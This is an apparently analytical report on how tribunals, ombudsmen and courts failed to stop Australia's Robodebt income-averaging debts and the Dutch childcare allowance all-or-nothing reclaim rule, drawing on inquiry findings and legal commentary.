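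These obstacles are harder to overcome for people who are ill, poor, homeless or unsure of the language, and the effect compounds. Suppose a person must get past the six obstacles in this section one after another. If people in one group have an 80% chance of getting past each, about 26% of them will get past all six. In a group with a 50% chance at each, only 1.6% will. A 1.6-fold difference at each obstacle becomes a nearly 17-fold difference over all six.

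The department had a partial remedy in the vulnerability indicators it placed on people's files. It should have left people with certain indicators out of the scheme or given them more help. But staff applied them inconsistently, and according to Schneider the indicators often lapsed, so vulnerable people went through the ordinary process.

The tribunal therefore saw an unrepresentative group of cases. People who had kept their records or found an advocate were more likely to reach it than people whose debts rested only on averaging because they had no records, even though those without records had the strongest legal case against the scheme.

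### What a low appeal rate shows

Officials took the small number of appeals as a sign that the debts were mostly accurate. Critics thought it showed how hard it was to appeal. The appeal rate alone cannot settle this, because it depends on both the share of debts that are wrong and the willingness of people with wrong debts to challenge them, and neither is known. The following two invented cases both produce a 2% appeal rate.

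| Out of 100,000 debts | Accurate scheme, easy appeals | Inaccurate scheme, hard appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong debts | 2,000 | 70,000 |
| Appeals against wrong debts | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Appeals against correct debts | 200 | 200 |
| Share of appeals that should succeed | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong debts that nobody appealed | 200 | 68,200 |

The share of successful appeals is also the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them either. A press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, an online collection of reports of harm from automated systems, said that the AAT had changed 22% of the Centrelink decisions it reviewed in 2015–16. It quoted a welfare-rights network that was surprised by how high the rate was for debts. A high rate is a good reason to look further, but it covers only the debts that people appealed.

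The department could have told the two cases apart by checking debts that nobody appealed. If it had drawn 500 of them at random and obtained the payroll records from employers, it would have expected to find about one wrong debt in the accurate scheme and about 348 in the inaccurate one. Officers used to investigate 40 times as many files every year, and the department still had the legal power to demand the records, so its failure to check is hard to excuse on grounds of cost.

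Whiteford's income data suggest that Robodebt was much closer to the second case, since roughly two-thirds of the debts probably rested on wrong income figures. This is enough to reject the officials' explanation but not to fully establish the critics', because some people may have believed the letter or decided that a small debt was not worth disputing. Interviews with a random sample of people who paid without appealing would help separate these motives. Better still, the department could have run a trial in which half of the recipients got the usual letter and half got one with a telephone number and a fortnight-by-fortnight calculation, then compared how many in each group asked for a review. If the clearer letter had led to many more successful challenges, the usual letter must have been keeping people from appealing.

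The timing of appeals is weaker evidence. The number of debt decisions by the tribunal rose steadily from January 2017, when the scheme was in the news, which fits with people learning that they could challenge their debts. But the department had begun sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, and some of those cases would have been reaching the tribunal by then anyway.

A fall in appeals can look like an improvement in decisions even while a serious fault is coming to light. In 2023–24 AAT1 received 4,741 cases about welfare payments, 36% fewer than the year before, but the share of decisions changed rose from 26% to 49%. Services Australia linked that year's results to several rulings on income apportionment, another unlawful way of assigning earnings to fortnights, which it had stopped using in December 2020.

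Another reason so few Dutch parents appealed is that, as long as the highest court accepted the all-or-nothing rule, a parent with one unproven payment had little chance of winning. A competent lawyer might well have advised her not to try. Officials who sampled unappealed files would have found that the agency was applying the rule correctly. They would have seen the injustice only if they had also asked whether a missing €300 justified taking back €8,000.

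## Australia: tribunal rulings that did not stop the scheme

People who challenged an averaged debt at the tribunal had a good chance of winning. Between 2016 and 2022, AAT1 members questioned averaging in 431 of the roughly 545 decisions that dealt with it, or 79%. The department kept averaging until November 2019.

### From internal review to AAT1

A recipient had to go through two internal reviews before reaching the tribunal, the first by the original decision-maker and the second by a more senior "authorised review officer". How often either changed a debt is unknown.

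These officers were less likely to correct debts based on averaging because the department itself accepted the method. According to The New Daily (2023), Elizabeth Bundy, who was in charge of internal review, told the Royal Commission that there was a belief in the department that it could rely on tax data when it could not contact an employer. If a person had no payslips, the reviewing officer therefore had only the same average to go on. When the Commission's lawyer put it to Bundy that there had been no evidence for such debts, she conceded that "in hindsight" the assumption was flawed.

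AAT1 members did not have to accept that assumption. They could affirm a debt, vary it, or set it aside and either decide the amount themselves or send it back to the department. In the 431 decisions, the member was not satisfied that the debt was accurate, because the department had calculated all or part of it by averaging. Only some members also held the debt unlawful. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript of a minister's answer in Parliament, instead gives 424 cases. Carney (2023), a law professor who had sat on the tribunal, refers to 220 rulings that invalidated Robodebt debts, a count that may include only those that rejected averaging on legal grounds.

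About 114 decisions accepted averaging, so the department could point to disagreement among tribunal members, though they disagreed little about the law. The Canberra Times reported the Royal Commission's finding that those decisions, unlike Carney's, did not consider the statutory provisions and legal principles that might make averaging unlawful.

### Why an average could not prove a debt

Terry Carney made the first of his five decisions against averaging on 8 March 2017, setting the debt aside. Kyrou recounts that before deciding, Carney used a statutory power to require the department to answer specific questions of law, and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend. Its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful.

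*Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) later explained the legal argument in public. Under the Social Security Act, a debt exists only if a provision of the Act creates it, and no provision creates one merely because two sets of records disagree. Centrelink must show that a person received more than they were entitled to. Unless the person's income never changed, dividing a yearly total by 26 cannot show this, because the result is an average and not what the person earned in a particular fortnight.

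Carney also relied on *McDonald*, a 1984 Federal Court case, for the rule that Centrelink has to produce evidence of an overpayment, and that without sufficient evidence there is no debt in law. He added the *Briginshaw* principle, under which a grave allegation needs more than inexact proof or indirect inference. A recipient who had lost their payslips could therefore still win, because the department first had to prove the debt.

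If someone complained that averaging was inaccurate, the department could have responded by correcting that person's debt, but Carney's argument applied equally to the debts of people who never complained.

Officials had two replies. The first was that decision-makers may rely on the best evidence available at the time, as Annette Musolino, the department's chief counsel, told its secretary in 2018. According to a summary of its findings by the Attorney-General's Department (2023), the Royal Commission rejected this because the best available evidence must still be capable of supporting the decision. For example, a record that cannot show what someone earned in May is not proof of those earnings, even if it is the only record on file.

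The other reply was that the department averaged only as a last resort, which Bundy told the Commission meant after two failed attempts to contact the recipient. Kyrou accepts that the law allowed averaging as a last resort in very rare circumstances, but the Commission found that calling it a last resort did not affect whether averaged tax data could justify a debt. Robodebt fails on either view, because the department had stopped using its power to get payroll records from employers and so had not exhausted its other options.

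### Why the rulings lacked general effect

After an AAT1 decision against the department, one of its lawyers advised on whether to appeal. The lawyer who reviewed Carney's March 2017 ruling found no error of law or grounds for appeal, and a more senior lawyer agreed. Bundy accepted at the Royal Commission that by not appealing, the department had in effect admitted the ruling was correct. If so, the department had reason to stop averaging, or at least to ask what the ruling meant for everyone else's debts. Instead, it treated the matter as closed once it had dealt with that one case.

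It could legally do this because an AAT1 decision applied only to the debt under review. American lawyers call it "administrative non-acquiescence" when an agency obeys a ruling in the individual case but leaves the underlying policy unchanged. Carney objected that this benefits the few people with the resources to fight and disadvantages the many without them.

Losing at AAT1 also cost the department little. The average debt was about A$4,100. If the 431 debts that tribunal members questioned were of average size, writing them all off would have cost about A$1.8 million, or 0.1% of the A$1.76 billion the government claimed from averaging. Even if those debts were several times larger than average, the losses gave the department almost no financial reason to change.

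Appealing to AAT2 would have been riskier for the department because it would probably have led to a published decision that lawyers, journalists and other recipients could read. In May 2018 a department lawyer advised against appealing because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and risk undermining the whole approach.

A more creditable reason for not appealing was that a recipient who had won at AAT1 would have faced a second, more formal hearing, which could be hard on someone ill or poor. The Royal Commission doubted that this explained the department's conduct. It also pointed out that the government's litigation principles required officials to weigh the recipient's welfare against wider concerns, which here included whether a national programme was lawful. The department could have eased the burden on the recipient by promising not to recover the debt whatever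 the result, but a tribunal or court might then have doubted that there was still a dispute to decide.

Tribunal members often did not know what their colleagues had decided. The Commonwealth's "model litigant" obligations require it to help the tribunal reach the right decision, including by pointing out arguments against its own case. The Commission found that the department did not tell members about the adverse rulings or its decision not to appeal them, according to the Attorney-General's Department summary. The department then justified further averaging on the ground that not every member had rejected it. Its silence probably contributed to the inconsistency it relied on, because members who accepted averaging might have decided differently if they had seen Carney's reasons.

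The tribunal also contributed by not publishing important AAT1 decisions. The Commission saw no obvious reason why it could not have published them with the names removed, and Carney partly blamed the tribunal's leaders for this. He thought publicity would have encouraged recipients to question their debts instead of assuming that Centrelink must be right.

Winning at AAT1 made it harder to challenge averaging in court. A person ordinarily had to use the tribunal first, and those who won there had nothing left to appeal. Lawyers who wanted a test case needed a client who had lost at the tribunal or was willing to bypass it, and who could face the strain and publicity of suing the government. Carney criticised legal aid commissions and the pro bono arms of large law firms for not trying harder to find one. He was more sympathetic to welfare-rights bodies, which risked losing their casework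 funding if they campaigned too openly. He contrasted their difficulties with *Green v Daniels*, in which the High Court quickly struck down a comparable illegality in welfare administration in 1977, before most of the modern review system existed.

The department's later figures confirm that the rulings changed little. In the financial years 2017–18 to 2019–20, it still used averaging in 52% to 66% of debt calculations. That is lower than the 76% of people with averaged debts in the online system's early months, but the later figures count calculations rather than people, and the department had also changed its letters and procedures in the meantime. In June 2018, 15 months after Carney's first ruling, the responsible minister also approved a proposal to extend enforcement by letting officials ban people with Robodebt debts from leaving the country.

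### A branch of 400 and 13,000 decisions

Asked at the Royal Commission why she had not read Carney's ruling, Bundy said that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions that the tribunal made each year. The New Daily reported that she had not read the 2014 legal advice against averaging either, because it was "an extremely busy time" and she had assumed that others had resolved the issue.

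Reading every tribunal decision would have added about 33 a year to the work of each member of the branch, which would have been burdensome but possible. The department needed to read only the 431 that questioned averaging, which came to about 62 a year, or one in every 210 decisions the tribunal made. One lawyer could have read them all if someone had picked them out.

By April 2017 the department had a document summarising tribunal cases about the online system. Bundy, the head of internal review, sent it to Musolino, the chief counsel, on 19 April. On 18 May, ten weeks after Carney's ruling, Bundy sent an update that summarised the ruling and noted that there were no grounds for appeal. The Commission inferred that the ruling's importance was obvious to Bundy and found that she should have read the decision and, if necessary, sought legal advice on what it meant for the scheme.

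The department had no system for identifying a legal principle that several tribunal members had adopted, or for bringing it to senior officials. Its arrangements with the Department of Social Services, the separate department responsible for welfare law and policy, dealt with each decision as a case to appeal or accept. Kyrou adds that officials did not tell the secretary who administered the welfare legislation about the adverse decisions, even though that secretary had a statutory duty to have due regard to relevant tribunal rulings.

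The department's lawyers had read the rulings and could find no error in them, yet the department continued to act as if they were wrong. Workload does not explain this, though it may explain why Bundy personally missed a particular document. More staff would have helped only if someone had asked them to look for common problems. By May 2018 at least one lawyer had understood what a public ruling could do to the scheme and had advised avoiding one, so from then on, if not earlier, the failure was mainly a choice.

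### What the departments kept from the Ombudsman

An ombudsman can investigate a whole programme without waiting for an individual to appeal. Glenn's inquiry, which began in January 2017, was therefore a chance to overcome the tribunal's limits. Its aims included examining whether the scheme followed the law.

In 2014, Social Services' lawyers advised that entitlement depended on what a person actually earned each fortnight and that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Three of its officials, including Catherine Halbert and the deputy secretary Serena Wilson, met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017. All three knew about the advice, according to the Royal Commission, and none mentioned it.

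Social Services then asked one of the lawyers behind the 2014 advice to look at the matter again. The new advice supported averaging as a last resort. The Commission found that this advice was wrong, that pressure from an official had influenced the lawyer, and that the department had probably requested it to justify continuing the scheme.

On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging. Officials drafted a reply with both advices attached but sent it with only the favourable one. The Commission found that Wilson had decided to leave out the other. Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman a 2015 ministerial document that referred to a possible change in the law. After his office asked about it, Social Services sent both advices on 1 March, with a false explanation that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to address the earlier concerns.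 It withheld the instructions on which the lawyers had based their 2014 advice, which would have shown that the explanation was false.

Human Services, the department that ran Centrelink, was not candid either. It held two further pieces of legal advice that the Ombudsman's request covered. The Commission found that Musolino knew this and took no steps to provide them.

The secretary of Social Services, Mr Pratt, then signed a letter assuring the Ombudsman that the scheme was operating in line with the legislation. He did not know about the 2014 advice, but the Commission criticised him for giving the assurance without checking. Glenn gave the letter substantial weight and printed it as an appendix to his April 2017 report. Both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme, and a later minister received a briefing that wrongly attributed an endorsement to the report.

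The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred for investigation, repeats that misreading by stating that the Ombudsman "determined" that the scheme complied with legislative requirements. The Royal Commission more precisely traces the assurance to Pratt's letter and notes that Glenn's report did not answer the concerns about the scheme's fundamental features.

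In 2018, before the public knew what officials had withheld, Carney called it unforgivable that the Ombudsman did not press the legal question. The deception makes that criticism too harsh, but does not fully answer it. Glenn's office had both pieces of legal advice by 1 March 2017, more than a week before it circulated a draft report. Anyone comparing them could see that government lawyers had given two very different answers, and the Ombudsman could have sought an independent opinion.

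Something similar happened in 2019. Michael Manthorpe, by then the Ombudsman, drafted a follow-up report with a section on the scheme's legality. Renée Leon, secretary of Human Services since 2017, urged him to remove the section, arguing that it might influence a pending court case and that the legal position was "not uncertain". He removed it. Two weeks later, on 27 March, government lawyers advised Leon that the person suing over the debt had good prospects of winning. She did not correct what she had told Manthorpe, although his final report was still two days away.

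### Other warnings and missing checks

The Office of Legal Services Coordination, which oversees the Commonwealth's use of lawyers, might also have intervened. In 2017 it asked whether Robodebt raised a significant legal issue that the department should report, and Musolino told it there was none. The office had no power to demand a report, and its official kept no written record of the conversation. The Royal Commission called this a major missed opportunity and thought a proper report in early 2017 might have ended the scheme sooner.

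The Administrative Review Council could have compared AAT1 decisions and told the government about the pattern. But the government had stopped funding it in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt. Kyrou thinks a functioning Council would probably have publicly recommended ending the scheme, which is plausible but impossible to test.

Carney had more influence after he left the tribunal. In September 2017, after almost 40 years of service, he learned that the government would not renew his appointment. The Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Carney told *The Canberra Times* that he was pleased because the decision freed him to criticise the scheme sooner. *The New Digital Future for Welfare*, which he published in April 2018, argued that Centrelink had always been legally responsible for proving the debts it claimed.

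The article and another tribunal decision against averaging worried some officials at Social Services. They asked a private law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice, and in August 2018 the firm sent a draft concluding that averaging in this way was unlawful. Social Services paid the invoice but never had the draft finalised or passed it to its minister. The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, said the draft should at least have led to an immediate request for advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. The Solicitor-General's advice arrived more than a year after the draft.

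### Masterton, Amato and the end of averaging

Court proceedings put pressure on the department, which the tribunal had not done. On 4 February 2019 a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Five days later the department recalculated the debt, and in May, as the case approached a hearing, it cancelled the debt entirely. A court generally decides only live disputes, so the department could argue that nothing remained to decide. The Royal Commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging and to avoid revealing its own legal position.

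Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. The government reduced her debt to zero as well, but it had already taken her tax refund. According to Carney, the case continued only because the government would not pay interest on the money it had to return.

Masterton's case never produced a ruling on averaging, but it forced government lawyers outside the department to assess whether averaging was legal. In draft advice of 27 March 2019, they rated her prospects as good and recommended a further opinion from senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General. The department took five months to prepare and deliver the request. On 24 September, the Solicitor-General advised that the process did not comply with welfare law. In October, another barrister told the department that it had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim.

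Even then the department was slow to act. Leon did not give the Solicitor-General's opinion to her minister until 29 October, and Social Services received it on 7 November. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. That was eight weeks after the Solicitor-General's opinion, nearly eight months after the draft advice in Masterton's case, and 32 months after Carney's first decision.

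The declaration in *Amato* came on 27 November, eight days after the announcement. It gave other recipients a public legal result to rely on, but the practice had already stopped. The threat of a judgment had done more to stop it than hundreds of tribunal decisions, because the department could no longer accept defeat privately, one debt at a time, as it had nearly managed to do twice in the Federal Court.

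### What the officials intended

The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that there had been "dishonesty and collusion" to stop the scheme's lack of a legal basis from becoming known. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The two bodies reached the following conclusions about five of the six.

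| Official | Royal Commission | National Anti-Corruption Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, Human Services | Knew that the 2015 Cabinet proposal left out averaging and its legal problems, and helped to word it | Corrupt: intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal |
| Serena Wilson, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Corrupt: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
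| Catherine Halbert, Social Services | Took part in conduct designed to mislead the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Annette Musolino, Human Services | Assured her secretary in 2018 that the legal position was strong, without a reasonable basis | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary of Human Services until 2017 | Did nothing of substance when she learned of evidence that averaging was illegal | Not corrupt |

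The sixth was Scott Morrison, the minister who authorised work on the proposal in 2015 and later became prime minister. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

The Royal Commission and the later inquiry both found that Wilson meant to mislead the Ombudsman, so the concealment in 2017 was more than a misunderstanding between departments. The Royal Commission's findings on Withnell focused on what he knew and what the proposal omitted, and it considered Cabinet the body likely to be misled. The later inquiry expressly found that he intended to mislead, but that finding concerned what he had told Social Services officers.

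The Royal Commission and the anti-corruption body differ most on Halbert. The Commission found that she, Wilson and a third official had acted in a way that "was designed to, and did, mislead" the Ombudsman. Its confidential chapter used broader wording, covering conduct that was intended to mislead "and/or" had that effect. That wording includes people who helped to send a misleading answer without intending to deceive anyone. The anti-corruption body cleared her of corrupt conduct, but this does not mean that the Ombudsman received an honest answer.

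Some of the difference comes from the questions the two inquiries had to answer. The Royal Commission examined how the scheme began and survived. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had to decide whether particular acts met the definition of corrupt conduct in its statute. It used the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, and applied the *Briginshaw* approach to serious allegations. Carney said the department had ignored the same principle when it accused recipients of owing money. The Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

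*Operation Myrtleford* also examined only specific events in 2015, 2017 and 2018. It did not reinvestigate the tribunal appeals, the Masterton litigation or the 2019 Ombudsman report, so its four clearances do not contradict the Royal Commission's findings on those matters. The Royal Commission did not attribute everything to deceit. It found no bad faith in Leon's decision on how to handle Masterton's case, and it blamed Bundy's inaction on a culture that discouraged officials from questioning the scheme. The department could limit the effect of the tribunal's rulings without anyone lying, as long as its lawyers treated each ruling as a decision about a single debt.

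## The Netherlands: courts that upheld the agency's rule

For most of the 2010s, the Dutch allowances agency could cite the highest court for childcare allowance cases in defence of the all-or-nothing rule. That court, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Raad van State, accepted the agency's strict reading of the law in 2011, kept it after internal debates in 2014 and 2016, and abandoned it on 23 October 2019. The Raad van State's *Verslag van de werkgroep juridische reflectie* (2021), a review by one of the court's working groups, traces the reasoning from ruling to ruling.

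The judges had to apply two acts of parliament. The Childcare Act set out who was entitled to an allowance and how to calculate it. The Awir, a general act on several income-dependent allowances, covered advances and repayment. The Childcare Act did not specify what should happen when parents had paid only part of their childcare costs, and the agency adopted its all-or-nothing rule to deal with those cases.

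### From no proof to incomplete proof

In June 2011 the Division ruled on the case of a parent who had no convincing evidence of paying a childminder in cash. The judges reasoned that an allowance is a contribution towards costs, so a parent must be able to show that there were costs and how high they were. In a second case, that August, the parent could account for only about €1,600 of some €60,000 in costs over two years. Reclaiming the whole allowance was defensible in cases like these.

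On 19 December 2012 the Division first expressly applied the same rule to a parent who had proved most of his payments. He owed his childminder €9,275 and had paid €7,276. Under their contract, the childminder was to give him the parent's own contribution as a gift. He argued that he should at least keep an allowance for the amount he had proved he paid. The judges did not answer this argument. They upheld the agency's decision to reduce his allowance to nil, citing the 2011 rulings, which also contained no reasoning about partial payment.

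The courts gave a reason in November 2013, when the Division upheld a district court's ruling against a mother who had paid most of her bill but, in the agency's view, no contribution of her own. The district court had held that "costs" are expenses that reduce a person's own wealth. On that view, a parent who only passes on government money has no costs. Raad van State later noted that this reasoning was weak because the agency went on to reclaim the entire advance, so parents in this position did lose their own money.

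### The 2014 ruling

The Division explained the rule more fully in a ruling of 2 April 2014. The mother had arranged care for two children, each for 53 hours a month at €6.10 an hour, which came to €7,759.20 for 2009. She left part of this unpaid until November 2011. She said she had been short of money and had agreed with the childminder to pay when she could. She asked for a partial allowance in proportion to what she had paid on time.

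Judges and staff lawyers debated the alternatives beforehand. Critics of the rule compared it with income tax, where someone who claims too large a deduction does not lose the whole refund. Others pointed to subsidies, which an authority may refuse entirely if the applicant breaks the conditions. The agency argued that parents needed an incentive to report their costs honestly, because a parent who overstated them would lose nothing if the only consequence was a correction to the right amount. That concern is reasonable, but a modest surcharge would have addressed it.

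The Division sided with the agency and gave a new legal argument. The allowance depends on the hours and price that the parent and provider agree on, which the Childcare Act requires them to put in a written contract. The mother had not paid the agreed amount on time and had not told the agency about any change in the terms. The judges concluded that the care had not taken place under a contract as the act required, and that she was therefore entitled to nothing.

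Inferring from late payment that there was no contract is the weak step in the argument, because a person who pays a bill late has broken an agreement that must already exist. But the argument conveniently applied to a shortfall of any size. In the mother's case, as in the earlier ones, the shortfall was the parent's entire own contribution. The agency now began to cite the contract requirement against parents who had paid most of their contribution, and the Division accepted it there too.

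### The €296 case and the exceptions

In the case the Division decided on 8 June 2016, a father could not prove €296 of a €9,589 bill. He relied on the proportionality principle in Dutch administrative law, under which the harm a decision does to someone must be proportionate to its purpose. The judges replied that the two acts were mandatory and left no room to weigh the harm against the purpose.

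He also argued that the gap, 3.09% of the bill, was a rounding difference of the kind the agency was prepared to overlook. The Division instead compared the gap with his own contribution and found that, at 23.21%, it was too large to ignore. These percentages imply an own contribution of about €1,275 and an allowance of about €8,300. A proportional cut would have cost him roughly €257.

The Division did limit the agency in other ways. In June 2016 it ruled that the agency could not reclaim an allowance more than five years after the end of the year concerned. In February 2017 it rejected the agency's view that a parent who paid one monthly invoice late lost the allowance for the whole year, because that would be disproportionate. The 2017 ruling is hard to reconcile with the Division's position on partial payment. The two questions arose under different provisions, but the judges were evidently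 able to consider proportionality when interpreting childcare law two and a half years before they did so for the all-or-nothing rule.

### Rotterdam and the other district courts

District court judges could have ruled differently, and in 2013 and 2014 the Rotterdam court did so by granting parents an allowance in proportion to what they had paid. The court set out its arguments in a letter to the Division, and judges from both levels discussed the letter at an informal meeting in February 2014. The Raad van State acknowledges that the Division never answered the letter and did not explicitly address Rotterdam's arguments in its rulings.

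The agency appealed against the Rotterdam rulings, and between July 2014 and March 2017 the Division decided nineteen of these appeals in the agency's favour. The Rotterdam court then followed the Division's rulings. In *Tussen wet en recht*, the Division's president, van Ettekoven (2021), praised the Rotterdam judges for their courage.

The other district courts generally ruled as the Division did. They examined their own part in the affair in *Recht vinden bij de rechtbank*, an October 2021 study that Raad van State quotes from. It drew on analyses of each court's cases and the recollections of judges who had heard them. The study found no uniform approach from 2010 to 2013, though most courts had thought it clear how to decide. Many parents lacked proof of payment, a written contract or both. Some courts saw strong signs that parents, and not only childminding agencies, were deliberately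 abusing the scheme, and concluded that they should apply the law strictly. Suspected fraud played a smaller part in later cases.

Judges' memories are weak evidence of how many parents had cheated, especially because these judges had made the decisions under review. The study is more reliable evidence that most of them did not know what happened to a family once the agency started collecting. The courts also rejected many appeals without examining the debt, because the parent had missed the deadline for paying the court fee or stating the grounds of appeal.

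Van Ettekoven said the Division kept the rule for so long partly because legal scholars and lower courts, except the one in Rotterdam, had not opposed it, though he said this was no excuse. The other courts' silence is weak evidence that they thought the rule correct, because any court that departed from it could expect the Division to overturn its ruling.

### Why the appeals did not expose the fault

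The Division ruled in about 1,600 childcare cases between 2009 and 2020, about 1,000 of them over allowances reduced to zero. Sixty-one judges took part, so each dealt with two or three of these cases a year on average. A judge usually sat alone, with half an hour set aside for the hearing. Under a settled rule, the judge mainly had to establish whether the parent could prove every payment. A parent who could not do so lost the case, however small the unproven amount.

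The early cases were also not representative of the later ones. The Division received only 24 childcare cases from 2008 to 2010, so it had little experience with them when it adopted the strict reading. Van Ettekoven recalled that many of the cases before 2015 involved fraud. Parents with small gaps in their records became more common after that, when the rule was already firmly established. The Raad van State now recommends that judges decide case by case until they have seen enough different cases to set a general rule.

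Case files were often incomplete. After the scandal broke, investigators established that the agency had withheld certain documents. The Raad van State found no sign of this in the appeals before the Division, but parents and their lawyers reported that papers they had sent in were missing from the court files. The constitutional law professor Besselink wrote in *De Afdeling Bestuursrechtspraak en de rechtsstatelijke crisis van de Toeslagenaffaire* (2021) that the parliamentary inquiry's report contained very strong indications that the agency had systematically kept files incomplete, at least in certain cases. Both accounts may be right, since judges cannot easily notice that a document is missing if they don't know it exists.

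The agency's representatives also made repayment sound milder to the judges than it was. Asked about the consequences for a family, they said that parents who had not acted with intent or gross negligence could pay what they could afford in 24 monthly instalments, and that the agency would not collect the rest. But when the agency calculated what a family could pay, it left out some of the family's other debts. Parents with a payment plan could therefore still face forced collection, which the Division did not realize.

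Judges who found an outcome too harsh often looked for a settlement, and from 2015 about 100 cases ended in one. Sometimes the judge noticed evidence in the file that the parent had paid, or gave the parent time to produce some, and the agency's representatives were usually willing to reconsider. Those parents got a better result, but nobody else could rely on it. The Division published nothing about the settlements, kept no register of them and did not inform the district courts. Raad van State concludes that the settlements kept the Division from reaching a more fundamental solution.

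A regular meeting of judges and lawyers discussed the rule repeatedly, so the Division had the capacity to reconsider it and did. A shortage of time was not the main problem. Some of those involved told the reviewers that colleagues had put great weight on consistency and that it was hard to raise concerns about the results in particular cases. Consistency normally protects people from arbitrary treatment, but here it meant that every parent with a small gap suffered the same injustice.

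The Division's mistake also affected parents who never came before it, because its ruling had general effect and closed off the route of appeal for everyone. In Australia, the department could carry on despite sound rulings because they lacked general effect.

### Pressure from outside

Opposition first grew around a different practice, stopping allowances for all the customers of a suspect childminding agency. On 8 March 2017 the Division ruled for a mother whose allowance had been stopped in this way in September 2014. The tax authority had neither told her what was wrong nor followed the rules for suspending an advance. She therefore had to prove her childcare payments only for the months before the stop, not for the whole year. Her lawyer, González Pérez, had won a narrow exception to the all-or-nothing rule.

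The ruling should have prompted the agency to look at the other families in the group. An official named Palmen wrote an internal memo about it, but according to a later reconstruction by the accountants PwC, the tax authority did nothing with the memo.

In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Dutch public bodies, published *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, a report on 232 of these families. He found that the agency had underestimated the harm to a large group of honest parents and could have prevented wrongful payments by less drastic means. Only a few of the families had taken their case as far as the Division. The report did not deal with the all-or-nothing rule. Raad van State suspects that the Division did not at first think the criticism applied to it, because it had ruled in these parents' favour.

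Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws pursued the families' story, as did two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. Parliament as a whole had been slower to object. In 2014, while pressing ministers to be stricter, the lower house voted down some members' request for an inquiry into how harsh and widespread the reclaims were.

Only two authors had written about the rule in the professional literature before October 2019. Elbert, a tax adviser, complained in 2018 that a parent could owe €18,000 when repaying €2 would have put matters right. In April 2019 the law professor Michiel Scheltema gave a lecture attended by several of the Division's judges. Using simplified figures from the €296 case, he asked how it could be proportionate to reclaim €10,000 over a missing €300 when the children had been to childcare and the money had paid for it. The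 Raad van State says that the lecture and the article based on it encouraged the Division to look for another reading of the law.

### The rulings of October 2019

The Division changed course in two rulings on the same day. One concerned a mother who could not prove €2,174 of her €15,769 childcare costs for 2014, or €8,016 of €15,937 for 2015. The Division now read the Childcare Act as letting the agency grant an allowance to a parent who had paid only part of the costs. The agency therefore had to weigh the parent's interests and avoid harming her disproportionately to the purpose of the decision. It could no longer automatically reduce the allowance to nil, though parents were not guaranteed a strictly proportional amount.

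The other mother had five children and owed €34,566 for 2010. The advances had gone straight to the childminding agency's bank account. A criminal court had convicted two people of offences connected with false applications, including hers. A new reading of the Childcare Act could not help her because she had received almost no childcare, so the Division also had to reinterpret Article 26 of the Awir, under which a person owes "the amount of the reclaim in full". It now held that the tax agency could reclaim less than the whole advance, or nothing, and that reclaiming everything from the victim of a crime was disproportionate.

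In February 2014, by contrast, the Division had held that fraud by a childminding agency did not relieve a father of having to prove his costs, and that reclaiming everything from him was not disproportionate. Article 26 had the same wording then, but the judges later came to understand the law and its effects differently. In 2019 they explained that the number of similar cases had shown them how serious the financial consequences were. They cited the Ombudsman's report and two studies by the Scientific Council for Government Policy, an official advisory body. One study warned that the government expected people to manage their affairs better than many could.

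Besselink found it remarkable that the judges needed reports from official bodies to recognise that people who had appeared before them had been ruined. Much of this information had been in the cases for years, although the agency's assurances about payment plans had made the consequences look milder.

### Whether the law required the rule

On 17 December 2020, more than a year after the rule had ended, a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The inquiry found that the administrative courts had for years made an essential contribution to a harsh practice that the law did not require, and had neglected their duty to protect individuals. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, the same day van Ettekoven's reply to the inquiry appeared.

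Van Ettekoven accepted that the Division had kept to the strict reading for too long, but argued that the legislature had left it little room. Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the constitution, and under the prevailing doctrine they cannot use the proportionality principle to override a mandatory provision in one. He considered Article 26 clear and summed up the legislature's intention as "no mercy". In his view, the new reading in 2019 strained the text and was an emergency measure that the judges took because parliament and government had failed to act year after year.

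The legislature had deliberately left out a hardship clause, which would have allowed exceptions when the normal rules worked out unfairly. The Council of State's advisory branch had warned that a mass benefits scheme needed one. The minister declined, citing advice from the Council for the Judiciary that such a clause could cause disputes and lead to frequent appeals. Parliament also rejected amendments to add one. A wish to spare the courts work thus helped keep out a provision that would have let them correct harsh outcomes. The legislature finally added a hardship clause for childcare allowance in 2020.

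A week after van Ettekoven's article, Besselink replied that neither the text nor the purpose of the law required the rule. Article 26 obliges a person to pay everything the agency reclaims, but does not determine how much it should reclaim. In its explanatory memorandum, the government stated that the agency could recover what it had paid beyond a person's entitlement. No provision of the Childcare Act took away the whole allowance over a partial shortfall. The act on rent allowance, by contrast, specifies when people are entitled only on certain conditions and when they are not entitled at all. Besselink added that the state needs a basis in law to impose such a heavy burden, and that if the act did not provide one, the judges should have ruled for the parent.

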